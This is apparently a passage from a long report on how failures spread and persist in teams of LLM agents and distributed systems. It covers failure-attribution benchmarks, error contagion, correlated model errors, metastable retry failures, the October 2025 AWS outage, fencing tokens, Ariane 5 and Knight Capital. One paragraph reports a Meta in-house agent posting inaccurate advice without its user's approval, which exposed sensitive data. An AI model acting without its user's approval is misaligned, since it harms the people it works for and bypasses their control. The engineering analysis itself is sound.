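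This blind spot probably matters much less now that the leading models reason before they answer. But the main tests used arithmetic and mathematics, where a model has all the information it needs to find the error. An agent acting on a stale read may find no error in its reasoning, however often it checks.

### Finding the agent responsible

After a team of agents fails, a model can read the transcript and try to identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test of this ability built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. In May 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also did too badly to be of practical use.

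*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models in October 2026. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
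| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |

This is a large improvement, although even the best model missed the step in about 60 percent of the long transcripts. The scores on those transcripts are all consistent with a set of only 28, in which one transcript would shift a score by 3.6 points, so the ranking is unreliable.

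Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from the internal activity of smaller models. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the short transcripts, the classifier was right 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for the best of three ways of asking the model. The model's internal activity apparently contained useful information that was missing from its answers. The researchers raised the model's score to 30.2 percent by changing this activity as it answered. They needed transcripts with known answers to set this up, so some of the improvement came from human judgements of earlier failures.

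In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to trace a failure to the right agent and step when part of the record is missing. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems, recording what each agent received as well as what it produced. With the full record, their standard method found the right agent in 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent. When they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were among the stronger models they compared. The human experts who labelled the failures sometimes disagreed, especially about the step, so even an excellent method might not score 100 percent.

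Both benchmarks are easier than an agent's task in a live team, because somebody has already established that the team failed. They also assume that each failure has one decisive step. The messenger's backlog has no such step, because every worker does its job correctly throughout.

### One outdated notice

An undetected error can spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about moving to a new data source. They tested six frameworks for building LLM teams (LangChain, MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL). In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams that had a reviewer or a quality checker.

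Xie and colleagues model the spread much like an infection. Each agent that has accepted the error gives every agent that reads its messages a chance *β* of accepting it in the next round. If an agent hears from three such colleagues, its chance of accepting the error is

1 − (1 − *β*)^3

For teams in which all the agents talk to one another, the best fit was *β* = 0.37, which makes this chance 75 percent. Agents that had accepted the error rarely dropped it, with an estimated chance of at most 2.5 percent per round in each of the four team structures tested.

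How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In LangGraph, an error that started with the supervisor reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7 percent. In CrewAI, the rates were 100 and 15.9 percent.

The experiment is a hard test of detection, because the notice came in instructions that the first agent was supposed to follow, and the team may have had nothing to check it against. A reviewer with the same outdated information as the author is no better able to find the mistake.

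### Copies that fail together

A second opinion is most useful when the second agent makes different mistakes. In October 2026, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater) tested this with the card game Hanabi, in which players give one another hints. Three copies of a model read the opening rounds of a game and inferred which of two hinting conventions a teammate was using.

Where the record contained evidence about the teammate, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11.5 percent. If the three copies of Opus made their mistakes independently, all three would be wrong together about 0.15 percent of the time. In fact this happened 9 percent of the time. The number of truly independent observers that would do equally well is

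ln(0.09) / ln(0.115) = 1.11

The second and third copies therefore added very little. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers. Opus, the stronger model, made fewer mistakes, but its copies shared most of them. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus used 13 times as many tokens, and three copies were still equivalent to 1.10 observers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found much the same in estimation problems. They used 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. Averaging the answers of thirty copies cut the error by a median of 1.7 percent. Thirty independent answers with no shared bias would have cut it by 74 to 79 percent. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers 93 percent closer together but left the shared error in place. Agents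 that revised their answers alone did at least as well as those that debated. An agent that takes other agents' agreement as evidence that it is right could therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Giving agents different roles doesn't reliably stop them from making the same errors. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave one model the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert. The correlation between two roles' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the roles and the task. A correlation of 1 would mean that both roles always failed on the same questions.

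Mixing different models reduces shared errors somewhat. In the Hanabi test, the members of teams that mixed four Claude models were all wrong together 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for teams of Opus copies, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average. But different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

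A group of models that votes can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but voting provided no way to identify which one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how often models fail together instead of assuming that models from different companies are independent.

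### What a checker needs

Checkers do improve detection when they have an ability or information that the original agent lacked. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a team improved when the stronger of two models checked the weaker one's plan, and got worse when the models swapped roles. Using one model for three roles brought no improvement. The pilot used only two models and one benchmark, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. In their broader comparison of team structures, Kim, Gu and colleagues also credit the coordinator's checks with slowing the growth of errors in centralised teams.

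Xie and colleagues put their checker between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and sends them back to the agent that wrote them, and marks claims it can't settle as uncertain. At its stricter settings, it also looks for outside evidence about uncertain claims. The checker kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs, without changing which agents talked to each other.

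In Chen and colleagues' study, telling the investigating agent the correct answer to the original task raised its accuracy in identifying the failing step from 26.1 to 30.3 percent, and in identifying the responsible agent from 59.1 to 65.9 percent. Tests helped here too. When the agent could also re-run the failed system and try changes, its accuracy on the failing step rose to 33.3 percent. Agents in live use don't usually have the correct answer, but they may have a measurement that serves a similar purpose. In the SREGym tests, Stratus could see from the cluster that the service was still failing, which helped it repair many faults it had misdiagnosed.

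Millard (2016) developed a method that lets robots detect faults in other members of their swarm. A neighbour can see that a robot is standing still, which the robot's own sensors and signals may not show even when they are working.

A better model can make better use of a measurement like this, but it still needs the measurement when harmful and harmless cases look the same to the agent. The measurement must also cover the harm in question. Monitoring the health of running services, for example, would not have revealed the canary's bad image.

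## When automated repair keeps a failure going

Agents can detect a failure and then prolong it by trying to repair it. A program that gets no answer from a server usually sends its request again, which is the right repair if the message was lost. But if the server didn't answer because it was overloaded, the second request adds to the load. When thousands of programs do this at once, the server can stay overloaded long after the original cause has gone.

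Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, call this a metastable failure, meaning one that feeds itself and so persists after the event that triggered it has ended. They distinguish three states:

- In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from a temporary overload.
- In the vulnerable state, the system copes with its normal load, but a temporary overload can push it into a failure it cannot leave.
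- In the failed state, the system stays overloaded and completes very little useful work, even though the trigger has gone.

Operators often choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache of recent answers handles 90 percent of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database each second. Most time out before their answers can go into the cache, so the cache stays nearly empty and the database stays overloaded.

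### One retry per request

Retries can also keep a failure going on a server without a cache. Suppose a server can process 300 requests a second, in order of arrival, and each client resends its request once if it gets no answer within one second. The server cannot detect that a client has stopped waiting for the first request, so it processes both.

Now suppose the server stops for five seconds. The table compares two normal loads, both well within its capacity.

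| | 140 requests a second | 200 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests sent during the stop | 700 | 1,000 |
| Retries sent during the stop | 560 | 800 |
| Time to clear that queue | 4.2 s | 6 s |
| Requests arriving each second afterwards, with retries | 280 | 400 |
| Change in the queue each second | 20 fewer | 100 more |
| Result | Recovers in under a minute | Never recovers |

In both cases, when the server restarts, the queue is so long that every new request times out and its client sends it again. At 140 requests a second, the server can handle even the doubled load. The queue shrinks to 300 after 48 seconds, answers start to arrive within a second, and the retries stop. At 200 requests a second, the doubled load exceeds the server's capacity, so no client gets an answer in time even though the server is working at full speed.

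The dividing line is 150, because twice 150 is 300. Any load between 150 and 300 is normally safe but may never recover from an overload. Huang and colleagues give a general formula for the threshold:

stable load = normal capacity / (*w*<sub>L</sub> × *w*<sub>C</sub>)

Here *w*<sub>L</sub> is the largest factor by which the failure can multiply the load, and *w*<sub>C</sub> is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. With one retry per request, the threshold is 300/2 = 150. With two retries, it is 100. If the overload also halved the server's speed, the threshold with one retry would be 75. With unlimited retries, no load is guaranteed to be safe.

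A vulnerable system does not fail every time something goes wrong. If the server in the example stopped for only half a second, at most 100 requests would be waiting, and it would answer them before any client retried. Huang and colleagues looked for the boundary between disruptions that cause failure and those that don't, using a MongoDB database running on three servers. They briefly took away most of the main server's processor time. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times.

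| Normal load (requests a second) | Processor time removed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 s | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 s | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 s | Did not recover |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 s | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients sent about 20,000 requests a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. The researchers watched for 500 seconds and saw no recovery. An engineer who had tested only a nine-second slowdown would have concluded that the database would recover on its own.

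Engineers still have a reason to add retries, because retries lower the everyday error rate. If 1 percent of requests fail at random, one retry cuts the failures to 1 in 10,000. Brooker (2021) points out that a team watching its daily error rate will see retries as an improvement, although they can turn a small outage into a lasting one.

### Twenty-two failures

Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports (over 600, according to Huang's 2022 slides about the survey) for failures of this kind. They looked for a temporary trigger, something that multiplied the work, and typical emergency measures such as load shedding (turning away or slowing requests). They found 21 such failures in the reports and studied another inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations.

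Retries kept more than half of the failures going. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers, and load surged in about 35 percent of the incidents. The outages lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly four to ten hours. At least 4 of the 15 major outages in the previous decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were metastable.

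Engineers used load shedding in over 55 percent of cases, though this figure is partly a result of the method, since load shedding was one of the signs the researchers looked for. The survey also cannot show how common metastable failures are, because companies rarely publish reports on small ones and many reports left out details. In a few cases, the researchers could say only that a metastable failure was plausible. But the survey does show that these failures occur at many companies and can cause some of their worst outages.

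The Twitter failure did not depend on retries. Engineers were testing one of the company's core services at peak load on a busy day, and the extra requests formed a queue that filled the computers' memory. The software then spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory that a program no longer needs. This slowed the service and made the queue longer. Operators began to reduce the load about 35 minutes after the peak and reduced it further 23 minutes later. The load fell more than 20 percent below its level before the trouble began, but requests kept failing at a rising rate. The service recovered only after the operators restarted it.

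### Looking for the tipping point in advance

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* mostly explains failures that had already happened. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that Amazon was starting to use to find vulnerable settings before they cause a failure. An engineer describes a service's queues, time limits and retries in a short program. A mathematical model then estimates within seconds which settings look dangerous. A simulation checks those settings in minutes, and an imitation of the service on real servers checks them in hours. Engineers then need to run full stress tests only on the settings that still look dangerous.

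In one simulation, a server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients waited five seconds and retried up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. With a queue limit of 150 requests, the server had still not recovered when the simulation ended half an hour later, but it did recover with a limit of 35.

The time limit explains the difference. A full queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to clear, so clients have given up by the time the server reaches their requests. A queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds, so the server can answer nearly everything it accepts. With a shorter queue, the server turns away more requests but doesn't waste capacity on answers nobody is waiting for.

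Isaacs and colleagues stress that this failure can happen without a bug in the code. The server and its clients work as intended, and each passes any test run on it alone. Their models can predict the collapse because they include both the server and its clients' retries. In early results, however, retries made up a 20 percent larger share of requests after the surge in the imitation service than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. They had simulated at most three services that depended on one another, far fewer than a large cloud platform has.

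### Parts that recover alone but not together

Dijkstra's ring recovers from any state because all its machines follow rules designed to work together. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when engineers connect systems that each recover well alone. Each system can reach a good state if its surroundings behave properly, but those surroundings include the other systems.

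The researchers give each component a number that measures its distance from a good state, such as a server's excess queue, with 0 meaning full recovery. A component's actions never raise its own number, but they may raise another component's or stop it from falling. If such effects form a loop, the researchers say the combined system has a metastable fault. In the retry example, the client's retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server then spends its time on old requests instead of the ones the client still needs answered.

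Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure cannot happen without such a loop. Engineers could therefore rule out the failure by checking how each component affects its neighbours and finding no loop. But the proof applies only to the interactions included in the model. In one real case, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, and a program put it to sleep to cool down. A load balancer, which divides work among servers, treated the sleeping server as idle and gave it more work, so it overheated again. An engineer who modelled the servers' workload but not their temperature would have missed the loop.

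A loop does not always cause a failure, because the order of actions also matters. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular heartbeat. When a heartbeat stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, this repair went wrong:

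1. The remaining servers had to take on more work, and some became too busy to send heartbeats.
2. The manager treated them as failed. It put them to sleep and sent orders to wake others.
3. The sleep orders took effect almost at once, but waking a server took longer. In the meantime, even fewer servers were sharing the work, and more of them missed heartbeats.
4. When the replacements woke up, they were overloaded too, because the manager had put so many of the others to sleep.

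The number of active servers kept swinging up and down, even after the crashed servers had recovered.

The proposed remedy is for the manager to wake replacements immediately but wait before putting a server whose heartbeats are missing to sleep. The wait must be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the interval between heartbeat checks. If waking a server takes 60 seconds and the manager checks every 10, it should wait more than 70 seconds. By then the replacements are active, the load on each server has fallen, and the heartbeats have resumed.

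Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that their new manager always recovers, even if its designers do not know that overload stops the heartbeats. The proof assumes that a server stops being overloaded the moment enough others are active, but a server with a long queue would take longer. The manager's underlying rule is still useful: take actions that help the group recover first, and delay actions that might harm it until it has recovered. For retries, this could mean making clients wait longer after each failed attempt, or having the server answer original requests before repeated ones.

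### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon suffered a much larger failure of automated repair on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes about fourteen and a half hours of trouble in its northern Virginia region. It began with a race condition, which set off two emergent failures in other systems. (All times are Pacific.)

| What failed | Kind of failure | When | What engineers did to end it |
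|---|---|---|---|
| The database's network addresses | Race condition | 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | Restored the addresses by hand |
| Leases on physical servers | Emergent and metastable | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Slowed incoming work and restarted the managing computers |
| Health checks on load balancers | Emergent | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Turned off automatic failover |

Many other AWS services rely on the database, DynamoDB. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into a numerical network address. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, so AWS updates their addresses automatically. A program called the planner regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic. Three other programs, called enactors, carry out the plans. They run in separate locations and do the same work, so one can continue if another fails.

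Shortly before midnight, two of the enactors interfered with each other:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it to DynamoDB's various addresses. It met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans. A second enactor took one of the latest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
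4. The delayed enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It was relying on the check it had made at the start, which was now a stale read.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This removed every network address from the main record.

New connections to DynamoDB through this address now failed. The automation could not repair the empty record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any of the three enactors from applying a new one.

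The harm would not have happened if the enactors had run one at a time. If the slow enactor had run first, the newer plan would have replaced its old one, and if it had run second, its check would have rejected the old plan.

The enactors did use locks, which Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained in a talk (transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the enactors had to work even when DynamoDB was down, so they used a DNS record instead, with a separate lock for each address. A lock stopped two enactors from changing an address at the same time, but not from changing it in the wrong order. Rechecking the plan's age as part of each locked update would have kept the old plan out.

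Engineers traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began. By 1:15 they had a temporary fix that repaired some of the internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the records by 2:25. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) gives some of Howard's reasons for the delay. So many alerts were firing that the engineers took fifteen minutes to find the one that identified the problem. The plans also had long computer-generated identifiers that tired people found hard to compare.

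### Leases that expired before they could start

By 2:25 a.m. the original cause was gone, but customers still could not start new virtual machines on EC2, AWS's service for renting computing power. EC2 runs these machines on physical servers, each of which needs a lease from a management program. The program renews the lease by checking the server every few minutes, and the check relies on the DynamoDB database. During the database outage, the checks failed and leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running carried on normally, but EC2 could not place new ones on a server without a lease.

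When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to set up new leases across the whole region. There were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued more attempts, which added to the work. AWS describes this as congestive collapse. It also fits Bronson and colleagues' definition of a metastable failure, because the program's recovery attempts kept the failure going after the trigger had ended.

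The program failed because more leases had expired than it could replace in time. The failure did not depend on an unlucky order of events, so it was not a race. Any long interruption to the database might have had the same result, whether or not a race caused the interruption.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to cause more damage. At 4:14 a.m. they slowed incoming work and began to restart selected computers that ran the management program. Restarting them emptied their queues, so new attempts could finish before they timed out. By 5:28 a.m. every physical server had a lease. Emptying the queue would also immediately fix the server in the retry example, because it can handle 200 requests a second if it starts without a backlog.

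The recovery then overloaded another system. Every new virtual machine needs network settings, and a large backlog of updates to these settings had built up while the lease program was failing. The program that distributes them began to fall behind at 6:21 a.m., and new machines started without working network connections. Engineers reduced the program's load, and it caught up by 10:36. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the backlog made itself worse, so it was probably an ordinary queue that needed time to clear.

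### Healthy machines taken out of service

AWS's Network Load Balancer spreads traffic over many machines, and a separate system runs regular automatic health checks on those machines and removes any that fail. That system was now bringing new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy.

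The health check results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. This overloaded the health checks and delayed them. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole location that appears to be failing. Failover took more working capacity out of service, and some customers' remaining machines could not carry the load.

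AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers turned off automatic failover, the mechanism that was removing machines from service. The healthy machines came back into service without needing repair, which ended the connection errors even though network settings were still arriving late. Engineers turned automatic failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

This was emergent behaviour because the health checks, the failover and the delayed settings combined to cause harm that no single program was meant to cause. Whether the failure was metastable is less clear. The health checks added to their own overload, but engineers intervened an hour before the network settings caught up, so nobody can know whether the failure would have continued once they had.

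Other repair mechanisms failed in similar ways. Failed health checks caused some of the machines behind Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, to shut down while EC2 was still having trouble starting replacements. Redshift, a data analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired but could not get new machines, and the unfinished replacements left some customers' data unavailable until the following day. AWS's customer support site had a fallback for when an account system did not respond. The system returned incorrect responses instead, so the fallback did not start and the site locked out legitimate users.

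### What AWS changed

AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the race and add protection against applying wrong plans before turning them back on. It also announced changes to the systems that had failed afterwards:

- A limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover.
- Tests of how the lease program recovers, in addition to existing tests of how it handles large loads.
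- A limit on new work in the systems that distribute EC2's settings, based on the length of the queue.

The limit on removing capacity is particularly useful because it does not depend on a correct diagnosis. If a health check wrongly marks every machine as failed, the load balancer can still remove only some of them. However, the limit also makes the load balancer slower to remove machines that really have failed. The queue limit follows the same reasoning as Isaacs and colleagues' choice of 35 requests instead of 150.

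Fixing only the race would have left the lease program just as likely to collapse after another database outage, so the tests of its recovery are at least as important as the DNS repair.

After the outage, AWS engineers modelled the DNS system in TLA+, a language for describing and checking concurrent systems. Surfing Complexity reports that the original design did not contain the race and that later changes introduced it. Model checking might have found the race before the outage, but as with the Remote Agent, a check of the first version would have missed a fault introduced later. The engineers used Amazon's AI assistant to compare the model with the code, which could make it easier to repeat such checks after every change.

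*Surfing Complexity* also lists five features that were meant to make the system more reliable but combined to cause the outage: the spare enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an earlier plan. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* is more critical of AWS's written account. It asks why the first enactor was so slow, why a clean-up could delete records that were in use, and whether an enactor had fallen so far behind before. Howard's talk attributes the slowness to unusual delays in obtaining locks. The clean-up question matters more, because a rule against deleting the active plan would have prevented the empty record even if the old plan had been applied by mistake.

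### Retries by LLM agents

The programs in the AWS outage followed fixed rules and were not LLM agents. The retry calculation still applies to LLM agents, because it depends only on how many attempts they make and how much work the shared system can do. If a hundred agents rely on one overloaded service and each retries once, they double its load, whether the retries come from a language model or a fixed rule.

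Retries can also take LLM agents a long time. Under optimistic control, an agent that loses a conflict may have to repeat minutes of work. This gives other agents more time to change what it has read, so it is more likely to lose again. In a large team, this could halt the work, much like the rush of Cursor's agents to fix one small mistake.

Unlike the lease program, an LLM agent might be able to examine the queue, work out that its own retries were filling it, and stop. But it would need to see the queue, and the other agents would have to stop too. The proofs by Farahbakhsh and colleagues require that a component's own actions never take it further from a good state. They would not cover a team of LLM agents, because nobody can guarantee this of a language model's improvised repairs.

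Ordinary software can limit the damage without relying on the model's judgement. Suppose the server can handle 300 requests a second, and a program between it and the agents stops retries from adding more than 10 percent to the load. The safe limit on new requests then rises from 150 to about 273 a second (300/1.1), however often the agents try to resend them.

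## Does stopping an agent end the harm?

Turning off automatic failover ended part of the AWS outage because the machines it had removed were healthy and could return to service immediately. Stopping an agent often achieves less, because the effects of its earlier actions remain and another agent may repeat those actions.

### Locks that nobody releases

An agent stopped without warning cannot release its locks, much like the Cursor agents that failed while holding theirs. Every other agent that needs the locked file then waits forever.

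The usual remedy is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it. In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) thinks such locks should always expire but explains why expiry is not enough. When a lease runs out, the program that grants locks treats the holder as dead and lets another agent in. But the holder may only have paused. Clearing memory can occasionally freeze a program for minutes, and in an incident at GitHub the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. A late write can therefore arrive after another agent has taken over the lock, a fault the database HBase once had.

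The holder can't prevent this by checking its lease just before it writes, because the pause may come between the check and the write. (The Remote Agent's deadlock came from a similar gap.) Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time an agent obtains the lock. Every write includes the writer's token, and the storage system rejects a write if it has already accepted one with a higher token.

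Suppose a fuel depot holds 10 units, craft A needs 6 and craft B needs 4. With the token numbers from Kleppmann's example, the check works like this:

1. A obtains a lease on the fuel record with token 33, reads 10 units, and freezes.
2. The lease expires. B obtains a new lease with token 34, reads 10 units, and writes 6.
3. A wakes up. It still has the old reading, so it tries to write 4, using token 33.
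4. The depot has already accepted token 34, so it rejects A's write.

A can now obtain a new lease, read from the record that 6 units remain, and claim them all. Without the check, the record would have shown 4 units left even though the two craft had claimed all 10. The token protects only the record, so A must not burn any fuel until the depot has accepted its write.

The storage system has to do the checking, so somebody must build the check into everything the agents share. This isn't especially difficult. etcd, which many systems use to hold their locks, comes with a small demonstration that lets an engineer reproduce the late write and then block it. Kleppmann thinks some locks don't need the extra protection. If a lock only keeps two agents from doing the same job twice, an occasional failure only wastes some computing.

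Fencing tokens also make it easier to choose a lease length. If a supervisor kills an agent one minute into a ten-minute lease, the others wait nine minutes. A one-minute lease would shorten the wait, but an LLM agent that thinks for five minutes would lose its lock while still healthy. With fencing tokens, that agent has to redo some work but can't corrupt the shared state. A separate program could renew the lease while the agent thinks, but it would need its own limit, or it might keep renewing the lease for a stalled agent.

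### Half-finished work

Releasing the lock doesn't complete the work the stopped agent left unfinished. Suppose an agent is moving 6 units of fuel from the depot to a tanker. It deducts 6 from the depot's record, and a supervisor stops it before it adds 6 to the tanker's. Those 6 units are now missing from both records, and the next agent to obtain the lock will plan with the wrong total.

One remedy is a compensating action, which reverses the effect of an earlier step. If that step cut the depot's record from 10 to 4, and another craft then took 2 units, the record shows 2. Adding 6 gives the correct figure of 8, whereas restoring the original 10 would erase the other craft's deduction.

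The system has to record the compensating action for each step before the agent takes it, as CoAgent's tools do with their undo actions, because a stopped agent can't report how far it got. Another program then has to carry out those actions. It should first obtain a new fencing token so that the old agent can't resume work during the clean-up.

The harm is harder to repair when somebody has already acted on what the agent produced. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes an in-house agent that posted inaccurate technical advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they had no permission to view. According to Meta, the agent did nothing except answer a question. Switching it off would have left the data exposed until somebody corrected the employee's change.

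### Two guidance units with the same fault

A supervisor that stops a faulty agent often starts another in its place. This works well if the fault was random, such as a worn part, but a replacement that runs the same program may fail in the same way. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how this kind of failure destroyed a European rocket on its first flight.

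Ariane 5 had two guidance units with identical hardware and software. Each could measure the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer. One was active, and the other ran on standby in case the first failed. On 4 June 1996, both shut themselves down:

1. Both units were running an alignment routine left over from Ariane 4. It served no purpose on Ariane 5.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to another format, which caused an error.
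3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The standby unit did so 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
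5. The rocket broke up at 39 seconds.

The engineers had assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults. If each unit had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing this way, both would fail on only one flight in a million. But the software error was certain to affect both units on this flight path, so the second unit offered no protection. Similarly, replacing a swarm's thirteenth worker with an identical one would overload the messenger again.

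The board concluded that the decision to stop the processors, not the error alone, doomed the flight. It switched off two healthy units, which could not be restarted because the rocket's orientation was too difficult to recalculate in flight. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists the remedies, including a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data. The board also wanted engineers to confine an error, where possible, to the task in which it occurs. Stopping only the alignment routine would probably have saved the rocket.

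Testing could also have exposed the fault. The board found that the simulations of the whole flight had used software imitations of the guidance units instead of the real ones. Nobody had tested the real units with Ariane 5's flight path, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification.

### How Knight Capital spread its own fault

An outside correction can make things worse if the people making it misread the cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened at a US trading firm on 1 August 2012. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.)

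Knight's order router ran on eight servers. It broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before 1 August, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, an old function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to update one server, and nobody checked the work.

That morning, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had never retested the function, so Power Peg kept sending orders indefinitely.

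Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders now activated it there too. If the servers shared these orders equally, the proportion that went wrong would have risen from one-eighth to all of them.

Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response, and the update was involved, but the fault was on the one server that had missed it. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It was left with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), the firm later agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the charges.

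Disconnecting the whole router would have stopped the trades without anybody having to find the bad server. Knight had no clear guidance on when to do this. It also lacked several controls that could have limited the damage:

- No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.
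- The main monitoring tool depended on people watching it. It did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at that limit would have prevented nearly all the loss. Knight already had automatic stops for some strategies in one trading group.

Knight also had an earlier chance to find the fault. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to past mistakes. After a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by using leftover test data, Knight changed only the controls for that kind of error.

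How much to stop depends on what the system can safely do without. Ariane 5 needed a narrower stop because a rocket can't fly without guidance. Knight needed a wider one, which was possible because a trading firm can disconnect from the market and lose some business. When a complete stop is safe, it is the better choice until somebody knows the cause.

### What OpenAI's agents left behind

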